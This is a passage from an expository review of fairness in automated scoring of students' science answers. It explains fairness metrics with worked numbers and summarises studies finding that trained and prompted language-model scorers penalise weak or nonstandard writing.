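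Feser and Höttecke (2021), in *Exploring the Role of Language in Physics Teachers’ Everyday Assessment Practice*, gave these four answers to 21 German physics teachers, who thought aloud while marking them and then compared the answers in pairs. Feser and Höttecke concluded that the teachers "moderately confound" content and language, meaning they did not fully separate what a student understood from how well the student expressed it. Feser, in *Physiklehrkräfte korrigieren Schülertexte*, adds that the teachers tended to judge language by its faults, but judged the physics by what students could do as well as by what was missing.

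Feser and Höttecke call their study exploratory, and it does not estimate how many points pupils lose for poor phrasing. It also examined the general quality of pupils' German rather than dialect or race. It does show that poor phrasing can affect how teachers assess physics.

Lemmi, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Language ideologies in science education*, studied how secondary science teachers at linguistically diverse schools in the United States assessed students' work during a course. They identified a "language-exclusive" outlook, in which teachers expect certain forms of language in a science class and regard others as inappropriate, and a "language-inclusive" outlook, in which teachers accept many forms. The two outlooks would lead to different readings of the roller-coaster answers, but the study did not measure a difference in scores.

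In *African American Language in Science Education*, Sedlacek, Lemmi and colleagues (2025) asked teachers to respond to several samples of student science writing, one of which contained a stigmatised feature of African American English. Teachers with more inclusive views of language appeared to be better at assessing and responding to the students' thinking. Their views on language predicted how they assessed even after the researchers accounted for existing measures of teaching knowledge. Teachers whose views on language seemed neutral about race also tended to hold what the researchers call oppressive views of race. These are associations, so they don't show that changing a teacher's outlook would change the teacher's marking. The study also looked at how teachers respond to students during a course, whereas a scoring engine learns from the points that human scorers award.

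A student's name can influence a reader too. In one US state, 70 high-school biology teachers rated the same piece of writing, attributed to either a Latina girl or a White boy. Overall, the supposed author made no difference. Non-Hispanic White teachers gave lower ratings when they thought the girl had written it, while Hispanic teachers and other teachers of colour gave higher ones, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. A testing body can prevent this kind of bias by hiding names from scorers, although they will still see the student's wording.

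Together, the science studies make it likely that some teachers let language affect their judgement of content. None measures how many points students lose as a result on a state science test. Texas's published examples show that scorers can also disregard language errors, since the student who misspelled "camouflage" got both points.

### What training and separate scales can achieve

Ordinary scorer training teaches people to match scores that others have already agreed on. In Georgia, scorers reviewed two borderline essays before they began, and the system locked out anyone who misjudged too many pre-scored essays hidden among the real ones. Johnson and VanBrackle found their large differences despite this monitoring, which could catch careless scorers but not a prejudice they shared with the people who set the reference scores.

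Nesbitt and Quesen want scorers to be trained on bias as well, and want the example answers used in training to come from students of different races, incomes and language backgrounds. Both ideas are sensible, but Nesbitt and Quesen don't measure how much either one helps. Johnson and VanBrackle suspect that scorers tolerate second-language errors partly because they have learned about them, and speculate that a better understanding of African American English might have changed the results.

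Pairs like the two roller-coaster answers would allow a more direct test. Trainers could include both versions in a qualifying set, with the same correct score, and show scorers when they had marked one down for its grammar. They could later slip new pairs into live scoring, as Johnson and VanBrackle did with essays, to check whether the training had lasted.

For writing tests, trainers would first have to decide which features to treat as dialect and which as mistakes. In *Redefining Correctness in Writing Assessments*, presented in April 2026, nine experts discussed this over three rounds and reached high consensus on how to classify 75% of the features they considered. Science scorers rarely need to make this distinction. If a question is not meant to measure grammar, a missing verb ending should not lower the score, whether it comes from a dialect, a second language or haste.

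Separate scales can help scorers distinguish scientific understanding from language skills. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, argue that teachers should judge spelling and content independently because they indicate different skills. The Hamburg researchers built their scales on the same principle. They scored each explanation of the astronaut puzzle independently on three scales, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for scientific consistency, up to 2 for vocabulary and up to 2 for sentence structure. They did not count spelling or punctuation.

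One expert scored 116 explanations on these scales, and a second, after training, independently rescored about a third of them. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* reports a Krippendorff's alpha between the two of 0.92 for content and 0.91 for language, where 1 is perfect agreement. Six more experts received the same training and agreed similarly well on eight of the explanations.

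Specialists can evidently learn to apply the two scales consistently. But two experts may make the same mistake, so their agreement can't prove that language had no influence on the content scores, just as a machine's agreement with people can't. The experts were also researchers in physics education, and temporary scorers working through thousands of answers might not do as well. Still, scorers who can record clumsy phrasing separately have less reason to lower the physics score for it. Developers can then train a machine on the content score alone and use the language score to check whether its errors mainly affect weaker writers.

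*NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* suggests that scorers might also check their own habits by comparing their judgements with those of PyrEval, the program that did not penalise unconventional grammar in essays about roller coasters. If a teacher gave lower scores than PyrEval mainly to essays with missing verb endings, the teacher would have good reason to reread them.

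## How unfair scoring is measured, and why the measures disagree

A fairness audit checks whether a scoring system errs differently for different groups of students. Auditors can choose from about half a dozen measures, and the same set of scores may pass on one and fail badly on another.

Suppose 1,000 students answer a science question, and 150 of them are English learners. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will look only at whether each answer earns the top score, and assume for now that the human scores are correct.

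| | Non-learners | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 850 | 150 |
| Answers to which people give the top score | 255 | 6 |
| Top answers that the machine misses | 20 | 3 |
| Other answers that the machine wrongly promotes | 25 | 1 |
| Answers to which the machine gives the top score | 260 | 4 |

### Accuracy within each group

The simplest audit works out accuracy separately for each group:

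accuracy = answers on which human and machine agree / all answers from the group

The machine correctly scores 146 of the 150 answers from English learners (97.3%) and 805 of the 850 from non-learners (94.7%), so by overall accuracy it appears to serve English learners slightly better. But it misses 3 of the 6 top answers from English learners (50%), compared with 7.8% of those from non-learners.

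Accuracy hides the gap between the groups because nearly all the English learners' answers fall below the top score, and the machine rarely misscores such answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows the gap more clearly, at 0.87 for non-learners and 0.59 for English learners. But kappa also tends to fall when a score is rare, so a low figure for one group doesn't prove that the machine treats that group worse. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes RSMTool, free software that compares human and machine scores group by group.

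### Average scores and the gap between them

Testing bodies commonly rely on the standardized mean difference, or SMD. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it in this way:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

A common rule accepts a standardized mean difference (SMD) of up to 0.15 for all students together, and calls for investigation if any one group's SMD is further than 0.1 from zero. If a top score in the example counts as 1 and any other score as 0, the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.44. Machine scoring lowers the English learners' average from 0.040 to 0.027 and raises the non-learners' from 0.300 to 0.306. Dividing these changes by the standard deviation gives SMDs of −0.03 and 0.01, so the machine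 passes, with both groups well within the limit of 0.1.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and a few strong students barely affect it. A machine can also be right on average for two groups but score one of them much less consistently. Studies of groups in working systems have mostly compared averages, according to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026).

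A related measure is the change in the score gap:

change = (non-learners' average − English learners' average, machine) − (the same difference, human)

Here the gap grows by 0.019, from 0.260 to 0.279. On a full scale of 0, 1 and 2, the average gap can shrink even when the machine scores strong English learners too low. Suppose all the errors so far are one point each, and the machine also raises five English learners' answers from 0 to 1. The average gap then shrinks by 0.014 points, although the machine still misses half of the English learners' top answers.

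### Bias amplification and its two parts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, look at the top score alone. They measure bias amplification as the difference between the groups' top-score rates under the machine, minus the same difference under human scorers:

bias amplification = (N − E, machine) − (N − E, human)

N is the percentage of students who aren't English learners who get the top score, and E is the percentage of English learners who do. Under human scoring, the difference is 30.0% − 4.0%, or 26.0 percentage points. Under machine scoring, it is 30.6% − 2.7%, or 27.9 points. Machine scoring increases the difference by 1.9 points, slightly more than the 0.7 to 1.6 points that Wang and colleagues found on five questions from California's science test.

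The measure splits into two parts, one for each kind of error:

bias amplification = (FP of non-learners − FP of English learners) + (FN of English learners − FN of non-learners)

FP, for false positives, is the share of the whole group that the machine wrongly promotes. FN, for false negatives, is the share of the whole group whose top answers it misses. In the example:

(2.94 − 0.67) + (2.00 − 2.35) = 2.27 − 0.35 = 1.92 percentage points

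The second part is negative even though the machine misses half of the English learners' top answers. Those three misses are only 2.0% of the 150 English learners, while the 20 misses among non-learners are 2.4% of the 850 non-learners. By this calculation, the difference grew because the machine gave 25 non-learners a score they had not earned. This explains the gap correctly, but a different calculation is needed to find a strong English learner's chances of getting the score she deserves.

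### Comparing answers of equal quality

Answering her question requires comparing answers that people scored the same. Of the answers that people gave the top score, the machine also gives the top score to 92.2% of those from non-learners and 50% of those from English learners. Of the answers that people scored lower, it wrongly gives the top score to 4.2% of those from non-learners and 0.7% of those from English learners. Both differences favour non-learners.

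Testing bodies have long used similar comparisons to find unfair questions. A question shows differential item functioning when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on it. Auditors usually estimate ability from the total test score, sort students into bands, and compare the groups within each band. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard calculation, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

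α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Within each band, A and B are the numbers of non-learners who succeed and fail, C and D are the same for English learners, and N is the number of students. The sums run over all the bands, and α is 1 if the groups have equal odds. To adapt this to machine scoring, an auditor can group students into bands by human score and count a top machine score as success. In the example, the band with top human scores has A = 235, B = 20, C = 3 and D = 3. The other band has A = 25, B = 570, C = 1 and D = 143. This gives an α of about 7.5, which means a non-learner's odds of a top machine score are about 7.5 times those of an English learner with the same human score.

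Another version looks at differences in average score. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, used it on a US test for English learners, to compare speakers of different native languages:

z = Σ w × (smaller group's average − larger group's average) / standard deviation

The averages are those within each band, and w is the proportion of the smaller group that is in that band. By convention, a z below 0.17 in size is weak and one of 0.25 or more is strong. In the example, z is −0.12, a weak effect, even though the same numbers produced an odds ratio of 7.5. It is small because 96% of the English learners are in the lower band, where the groups' promotion rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. The much larger difference in the upper band affects only 4% of them.

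Many-facet Rasch models use many scores at once to estimate both the ability of each student and the severity of each scorer, meaning how harshly that person or machine tends to score. A simple version is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = student's ability − scorer's severity − difficulty of step k

Pₖ is the probability that the student gets score k, and step k is the move from k − 1 to k. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), on second-language writing, uses such a model to calculate a fair average score for each learner, adjusted for the raters' severity. An auditor can add a term that lets the machine's severity vary by group.

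A proper estimate of severity needs several scores per student, but the example allows a crude one if we assume that everyone in a group has the same ability. On the model's log-odds scale, the machine is then 0.42 units more severe than human scorers towards English learners and 0.03 units more lenient towards non-learners. But severity is also an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the machine had scored three strong English learners too low and three weak ones too high, this estimate would show no extra severity.

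None of these figures shows why a machine errs. For older trained scoring models, Madnani and colleagues suggest comparing text features between groups of students whose answers got the same human score. If English learners who earned a 2 have much lower values on a grammar feature than classmates who also earned a 2, a model that relies on that feature will tend to mark them down. This is harder with models like BERT, which have no short list of named features to inspect.

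### Why no imperfect machine passes every test

Suppose a developer repairs the machine so that it treats equally good answers alike. Whoever wrote the answers, it will miss 7.8% of the top ones and wrongly promote 4.2% of the others. On average, it will miss fewer than one of the English learners' six top answers but wrongly promote about six of their other 144.

The English learners' top-score rate is now 7.7%, nearly double the human rate, and the difference between the groups has shrunk from 26.0 to 22.9 points. Accuracy still differs slightly, at 95.7% for English learners and 94.7% for non-learners. Kappa for English learners is 0.61, hardly better than before the repair. Only 48% of the English learners who get the top score deserve it, compared with 90% of the non-learners. A teacher using the top score to choose students for an advanced class would have good reason to trust it less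 for English learners.

In *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) set out the three definitions of fairness behind this conflict. "Independence" requires machine scores to be unrelated to group, which they consider too strict for a test because groups may really differ in what the test measures. "Separation" requires students who deserve the same score to have the same chance of getting each machine score, whatever their group. "Sufficiency" requires a given machine score to mean the same thing for every group. The repaired machine satisfies separation but not sufficiency. When groups differ in how often they deserve the top score, an imperfect machine can't normally satisfy both.

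Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, demonstrated the conflict with 26,710 spoken answers from a test of English. The test-takers were split equally among six native languages, and human scorers had marked each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers first built artificial scorers whose workings they knew. One took the human score, added random noise and fitted a prediction to the result. It had no information about native language, yet its SMDs were −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the usual threshold.

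The cause was the mix of scores in each group. A model working from noisy evidence predicts scores closer to the average, so it lowers many 4s and raises many 1s. Human raters gave a 4 to 41% of the German speakers' answers and a 1 or 2 to 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers. When Loukina and colleagues drew a sample with the same mix of human scores for every language, all the SMDs for this scorer fell below 0.02. The remedy was better accuracy at the ends of the scale, so studying quirks of German speech would not have helped.

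The researchers then compared three versions of a real scoring engine. They calculated the share of the variation in each version's errors that students' native language could explain, with a lower share meaning fairer scoring. They did this first for all answers and then among answers with the same human score.

| Version of the engine | Correlation with human scores | Explained overall | Explained at equal human score |
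|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features of speech | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each native language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
| Only the 34 features least tied to native language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The separate models are the fairest when judged by each group's average error, but the least fair when judged by score differences between speakers with the same human score. They get each group's average right by using the speaker's native language, so two equally good speakers can receive different scores because their native languages differ. In the version with all 77 features, Japanese speakers scored about a third of a point lower than Spanish speakers with the same human score, although the two groups' average errors did not differ significantly.

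Like the Japanese speakers, English learners mostly get low scores from human raters. A machine that pulls scores toward the middle will tend to raise their average, which can offset a penalty for their wording. An audit that compares only averages might then miss the penalty.

Loukina and colleagues argue that no definition of fairness is more important than the others in principle, and that the choice depends on how people will use the scores. On a state science test, English learners and their classmates receive scores on the same scale for the same knowledge, so comparing the scores given to answers of equal quality should come first. The change in the gap between group averages matters more to officials who use those averages to decide which schools need help.

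### Answers that are partly right

Errors can also depend on the quality of the answer. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied Hebrew answers to two biology questions, on why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. A biology education expert checked each answer for ten elements of a full explanation. For each answer, the researchers then counted how many of the ten elements another scorer judged differently. The other scorers were a second human expert, a BERT model fine-tuned on 669 students' answers, and several language models prompted with up to ten scored examples per element.

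The table gives the average number of elements on which each scorer differed from the first expert. The ranges cover both questions and, in the middle row, all four score levels.

| Elements present, according to the first expert | Second expert | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.09–0.17 | 0.71–1.10 |
| 4 to 7 of 10 | 0.11–0.50 | 0.86–1.50 | 2.25–2.96 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.27–1.18 | 0–0.09 |

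GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers but misjudged more than two elements in a typical half-right answer. The second expert did not have this problem, so it is possible to score half-right answers consistently. GPT-4o did worst in the middle range when it had only two examples per element. Claude Opus 4.5 was inconsistent, differing from the expert on an average of 0.91 elements for the first question and 3.86 for the second.

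The study covered only two questions. The researchers also wrote the prompts for GPT-4o, an older model, so better prompts or newer models might score more accurately. They did not compare students by race or language. But if one group writes more half-right answers than another, a machine with this weakness will make more errors on that group's work, even if students' identities do not affect how it scores. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues therefore want developers to check that a system is equally accurate at every level of answer quality. They note that students with partial understanding may benefit most from feedback, and that wrong feedback may confuse them.

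### Small groups

The invented machine misses half of the English learners' top answers, but there are only six such answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The interval for the odds ratio of 7.5 runs from below 2 to above 30. If the machine had missed two of the six instead of three, the difference from non-learners would no longer be statistically significant.

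Real audits often have even less data. Wang and colleagues looked at California questions with about 200 answers from English learners. On roughly 60% of these questions, ten or fewer of those answers had earned the top score. Developers use most answers for training, which typically leaves three or fewer top-scoring answers from English learners for testing. An audit of Black English learners, or of students who use a particular dialect, would have fewer still.

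Nesbitt and Quesen recommend collecting extra answers from small groups, which is the most dependable solution but costs money. Auditors can also pool results from many questions, but may then overlook a single question that is badly unfair. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to work with small samples. Empirical Bayesian methods generally move an uncertain estimate towards the pattern in the rest of the data. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also understate a real problem that affects only one small group. An audit of a small group may find no significant bias only because there were too few answers to detect any.

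### Human scores as the standard of truth

Every calculation so far has treated the human scores as correct. Suppose instead that ten English learners deserved the top score, but the human scorers marked four of them down for their grammar, and that the one answer the machine "wrongly" promoted was among those four. The audit counts that promotion as an error, although it was correct. The machine missed six of the ten answers that deserved the top score. The difference between the groups should have been 23.3 percentage points, but the human scorers widened it to 26.0 and the machine to 27.9. An audit against human scores can detect only the increase from 26.0 to 27.9.

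Using several scorers solves part of the problem. Casabianca and colleagues compare the machine with the "true score", the average that an answer would get from all possible human raters. They estimate how closely the machine predicts it from a sample of answers that two people have scored:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score / variance of the true scores)

PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean-squared error), which equals 1 when prediction is perfect, can disagree sharply with the usual measures. On one question, Casabianca and colleagues found a poor PRMSE of 0.25 but a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both normally considered good.

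Averaging over raters removes the effects of one person's carelessness or unusual severity, but not the effects of a prejudice that most raters share. Johnson and McCaffrey define bias in machine scores against this average, so their definition does not cover a shared prejudice either. In a companion chapter, Lane argues that there should be evidence that human scores are fair before anyone uses them to build a scoring system. She suggests having raters think aloud as they score, to check that they apply the rubric accurately to answers from different groups.

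Auditors can also check suspect scores against a separate measure. When Kwako and colleagues audited speaking scores, they matched students on their listening, reading and writing results, so they could examine the human scorers as well as the machine. Among high-school students with similar results on those other sections, the human speaking scores already differed moderately by native language, with an average z of 0.196, and BERT's scores increased the difference by only 0.025.

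A science audit could match students on their multiple-choice answers in the same way. But students have to read those questions in English too, so an English learner who understands the science might lose points on both parts of the test. The audit would then match her with classmates who know less science.

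## How wording affects a machine's judgement of scientific content

A scoring model can learn to mark down clumsy writing even when it is trained on perfectly fair human scores. This is because it processes wording and scientific content together, and students who understand the science also tend to write about it better.

### How text becomes numbers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "helmet" may be a single token, while a misspelling like "hellmit" is split into several. Hardy (2026) notes in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* that people can easily read children's phonetic spellings, but that these may fall outside a model's vocabulary.

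Each token starts with its own list of numbers. The model adjusts these numbers layer by layer to fit the surrounding words, so "sound" ends up with different numbers in "sound waves" and "a sound argument". Many trained scorers then combine the lists into one for the whole answer, called an embedding. A second program, the classifier, learns which embeddings go with which scores.

A model like BERT is trained to fill in missing words. Topic, vocabulary and sentence structure all help with that task, so each number in an embedding mixes information about physics with information about grammar. An answer that says sound "cannot propagate in a vacuum" therefore gets a different embedding from one that says it "can't go through where there's no air", although a physics teacher might give both full marks.

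The classifier uses whatever helps it match the human scores. Suppose it can't judge the physics in 200 answers, 100 polished and 100 clumsy. Fair human scorers gave 2 points to 70 of the polished answers and 30 of the clumsy ones, and 1 point to the rest. Giving every answer a 2 would match 100 of the human scores, while giving the polished answers a 2 and the clumsy ones a 1 would match 140. Training favours the second rule, which takes a point from 30 students with clumsy but correct answers and gives an unearned point to 30 students with polished but incomplete ones.

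How much a model relies on language depends on how well it can judge content. In a simple version, content and language are both measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of r. The model's reading of the content contains random error with a variance of e. The most accurate weighted sum of the two then gives language this weight:

language weight = r × e / (1 + e − r²)

If the model judges content perfectly, e is 0 and language gets no weight. If r and e are both 0.5, the weight on language is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. Two answers with the same science whose language differs by one standard deviation would then get predictions that differ, on average, by 0.2 standard deviations.

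A language model prompted to score answers processes text through similar lists of numbers, although it has no classifier trained on scored answers. Its general training may have led it to associate polished writing with correct answers.

### Eleven scoring systems and one physics question

In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (July 2026), Markus Feser and Paul Tschisgale tested whether machines mark down weak writing. They compared eleven scoring systems on 116 of the Hamburg answers about the two astronauts, which experts had already scored separately for physics (0 to 2) and language (0 to 4). Ninth-graders from four schools had written the 116 answers, which averaged 35 words.

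A full-mark answer explains that space has no air to carry the sound and that touching helmets pass the vibrations on. One of the rubric's examples of a 1-point answer is "The sound is transmitted via the helmets", which leaves out why the shouting failed.

Nine of the systems were trained scorers, which Feser and Tschisgale built by combining each of three embedding models with each of three classifiers. One embedding model was for general German, one for many languages and one for German science education. One classifier can draw only straight boundaries between scores, another can draw simple curves, and the third is more flexible. The researchers trained each system on nine-tenths of the answers and had it score the remaining tenth, then repeated this until it had scored them all.

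The other two systems were prompted language models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Their prompt contained the physics rubric, with examples, and an instruction that linguistic quality "must play no role". Because these models can give different scores to the same answer, each one scored every answer ten times.

The fourth column of the table shows the factor by which the odds of a score being too low, rather than correct, increased with each one-point drop in language score. The p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if language made no difference. P-values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

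| System | Agreed with expert | Scored too low | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General German, straight | 71.6% | 12.9% | 3.85 | 0.010 |
| General German, curved | 74.1% | 11.2% | 1.86 | 0.123 |
| General German, flexible | 75.0% | 9.5% | 3.54 | 0.054 |
| Multilingual, straight | 73.3% | 9.5% | 2.37 | 0.161 |
| Multilingual, curved | 77.6% | 6.0% | 2.47 | 0.110 |
| Multilingual, flexible | 72.4% | 11.2% | 3.63 | 0.012 |
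| Science education, straight | 78.4% | 9.5% | 1.34 | 0.499 |
| Science education, curved | 69.8% | 14.7% | 3.40 | 0.005 |
| Science education, flexible | 67.2% | 13.8% | 2.65 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 23.0% | 2.44 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.4% | 15.0% | 2.29 | 0.053 |

In all eleven systems, answers with weaker language were more likely to be scored too low, and the association was significant in five. Suppose GPT-4.1 has a 10% chance of scoring a well-written answer too low and a 90% chance of scoring it correctly. For an answer with the same physics score but a language score one point lower, the chance of scoring it too low would be about 21%. At two points lower, it would be about 40%.

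Clumsy and polished answers need to be compared at the same physics score, because an answer that deserves 0 can't be scored too low. Weakly written answers in this sample tended to have lower physics scores, with a correlation of 0.50. In a made-up example, 10 of 40 clumsy answers and 30 of 40 polished ones deserve a 2, and the rest deserve a 0. A machine marks down 4 of the clumsy 2s and 6 of the polished ones. It has then underestimated 10% of all the clumsy answers and 15% of all the polished ones, so it seems harder on good writers. But among the answers that deserved a 2, it marked down 40% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the polished ones. Feser and Tschisgale therefore included the expert's physics score in their statistical model.

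Feser and Tschisgale found much less evidence of the opposite error, in which better language goes with scores that are too high. It appeared in only two systems, both of which used the science-education embeddings. This imbalance doesn't quite fit the example of the 200 answers, in which polished writers gained as often as clumsy writers lost. They suggest that imprecise wording hides the evidence of a student's understanding, so the machine misses it. For the two exceptions, they speculate that embeddings specialised in science make a fluent but shallow answer look like a good one.

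These results are weaker evidence than eleven separate studies would be, because all the systems scored the same answers to one question and may well have made errors on the same ones. Each trained scorer gave too low a score to only 7 to 17 answers, so the estimates are rough. Even for GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.7. The trained scorers also learned from only about 104 answers at a time, compared with 3,000 for the Texas engine. One expert supplied all the reference scores, so any bias in that expert's judgement would distort the measured penalty.

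The three-point physics scale offers another possible explanation. Among answers that earned a 2, the clumsy ones may have been closer to the borderline than the polished ones, so a machine would mark down more of them even if language didn't affect its scores. Feser and Tschisgale call for experiments that change an answer's language while keeping its physics the same, which would test this explanation.

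### Misspelled and simplified answers

The Hamburg experts ignored spelling, so this study doesn't contradict earlier findings that spelling hardly matters. Feser and Tschisgale cite Ha and Nehm (2016), on misspelled words in scientific explanations, and Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), on spelling in content scoring, among the studies in which spelling mistakes and minor grammatical errors had little systematic effect on trained scorers. A likely reason is that one misspelled word leaves the rest of the answer intact.

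*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a similar result from a much harsher test of a scoring system built on newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The system scores a test of professional skills such as teamwork, in which writing quality is not supposed to count. The language models check each response for relevant features, such as a way of resolving a conflict, and a separate statistical formula turns these features into a score from 1 to 5.

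Walsh and Ivan corrupted 545 responses by changing, deleting or inserting characters at random. With 30% of characters altered, which makes a sentence barely legible, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 50%, when the text was close to gibberish, it fell to 1.70.

Walsh and Ivan also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the responses at different reading levels without changing their meaning. The originals averaged a US reading level of grade 10.5. Versions at grade 4.7 scored 3.00 on average, and those at grade 13.2 scored 3.22. The researchers call these differences very small or negligible, which is reasonable, although scores tended to rise with reading level. The lowest-scoring versions, at grade 3.2, averaged 2.89, but they were also about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost some content. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and the study covers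 one system.

Simple writing can also be clear. "Sound needs air. Space has no air." has a very low reading level, but its vocabulary is precise and its sentences are clearly connected. A vaguer answer, such as "It can't get there because there isn't anything for it", is harder to score, even with perfect spelling. The Hamburg language scale gives higher scores for precise vocabulary and clear connections between ideas, so it comes much closer to measuring vagueness than a spelling test or a reading-level formula does. A machine could therefore score answers with bad spelling and simple sentences accurately but still miss correct science in a vague one.

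### Comparing students by language background

Other researchers compare groups of students instead of rating how well each answer is written. *Is GPT-4 fair?* (Rodrigues, Xavier and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 graded short answers more leniently than people did but applied consistent standards across groups of students. According to Feser and Tschisgale, this study found no difference in accuracy between texts by native and non-native speakers.

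Both findings can be true. Some non-native speakers write clearly and some native speakers don't, so a penalty for weak writing may barely show up in a comparison of the two groups. A machine can also be equally accurate for both groups while scoring one too high and the other too low.

Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, tested many combinations of text representation and classifier on German answers to reading questions from PISA 2015, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The most accurate combination favoured students who mainly spoke another language at home, giving them slightly but significantly higher scores than their answers deserved. The machine was less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones, so groups with more wrong answers gained more.

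Such an advantage can offset a penalty for wording without removing it. Andersen and colleagues also found that unfairness was most evident on individual questions and grew with factors such as variation in students' wording.

"Non-native" can be too broad a category. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, trained on 480 scored essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, split equally among speakers of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

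When human raters placed an essay in the high band, the model did the same for 85.6% of German speakers' essays but only 51.6% of Japanese speakers'. The mix of training essays doesn't explain the gap, because Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost the same number (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed can't tell whether the model is biased or is detecting real differences within the bands, since the high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0. Real differences are probably at least part of the explanation. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', and a group that scores higher overall will usually score higher within each band too.

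The TOEFL results give people auditing science scoring a reason to separate English learners by first language when they have enough answers, since leniency towards one language group could cancel out severity towards another. The results don't show how the model would score science, because the TOEFL is meant to measure English.

### Trained encoders and prompted models

Encoders such as BERT interpret each token using the words on both sides of it, while GPT-style models predict the next token from those before it. Hardy combined 890 results from eight studies to compare how well the two kinds of model agree with human scorers. All the studies used the same ten questions for schoolchildren, five on science and five on reading.

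GPT-style models agreed less with human scorers than encoders did, by an average of 0.37 on a transformed kappa scale. If an encoder had a kappa of 0.75, a GPT-style model would have one of about 0.52. Hardy warns readers to trust only the direction of the effect. Agreement was lower on the reading questions than on the science ones.

How easily people could score a question did not predict how well the models scored it. The language models had the most trouble scoring a question that asked for one of a character's traits, even though human scorers agreed more on that question than on any other. The models often accepted a passing emotion, such as "frustrated", as a trait.

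The comparison partly reflects how much training the models had on the task. Researchers had fine-tuned all the encoders on scored answers, while most of the GPT-style results came from prompting alone. When both kinds are fine-tuned, the ranking can reverse. Gayed cites a 2024 study by Latif and Zhai in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was 9.1% more accurate on average than a fine-tuned BERT on six science tasks. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues likewise found that models did better on half-right biology answers with more task-specific data. None of the models in Hardy's analysis is newer than GPT-4.1 mini, so it doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 compare.

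A scorer with relatively high agreement can still penalize weak language. In the Hamburg study, the two prompted models had weighted kappas of 0.67 and 0.68, while the nine trained scorers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. But GPT-4.1 scored 23% of the answers too low, more than any trained scorer did, and it did so more often when the writing was weak.

### Telling a model to ignore language

The simplest remedy for a prompted model is to tell it not to grade the language. The Hamburg prompt did this, but weak writing was still associated with low scores. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a similar instruction in a controlled experiment. They wrote 60 correct answers, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. One informal maths answer began "u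 gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Their prompt told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

Both models still lowered the essay scores. On a ten-point scale, Llama deducted 1.90 points for informal language and Qwen deducted 1.20. They deducted 1.35 and 0.90 points respectively for non-native phrasing, and 0.60 and 0.30 for grammar errors. In maths and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, where Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths.

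A science explanation has something in common with both maths problems and essays. It has a right answer, but the machine has to find that answer in prose. The essays in the experiment were arguments about social issues, and it is hard to make the wording of an argument more casual without also changing how convincing it is. The experiment was small, and its models are old by late-2026 standards.

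Neither study ran the same prompt without the instruction, so they show that the instruction was not enough but can't show whether it helped. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues compared two prompts in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, using GPT-4o and 394 maths answers that contained features of African American English. One prompt didn't mention dialect, and the other told the model not to grade students on it. The second prompt raised scores by 0.34 points on a scale of 0 to 4, and by 0.26 points for copies of the answers in which the researchers had changed one dialect feature to standard English.

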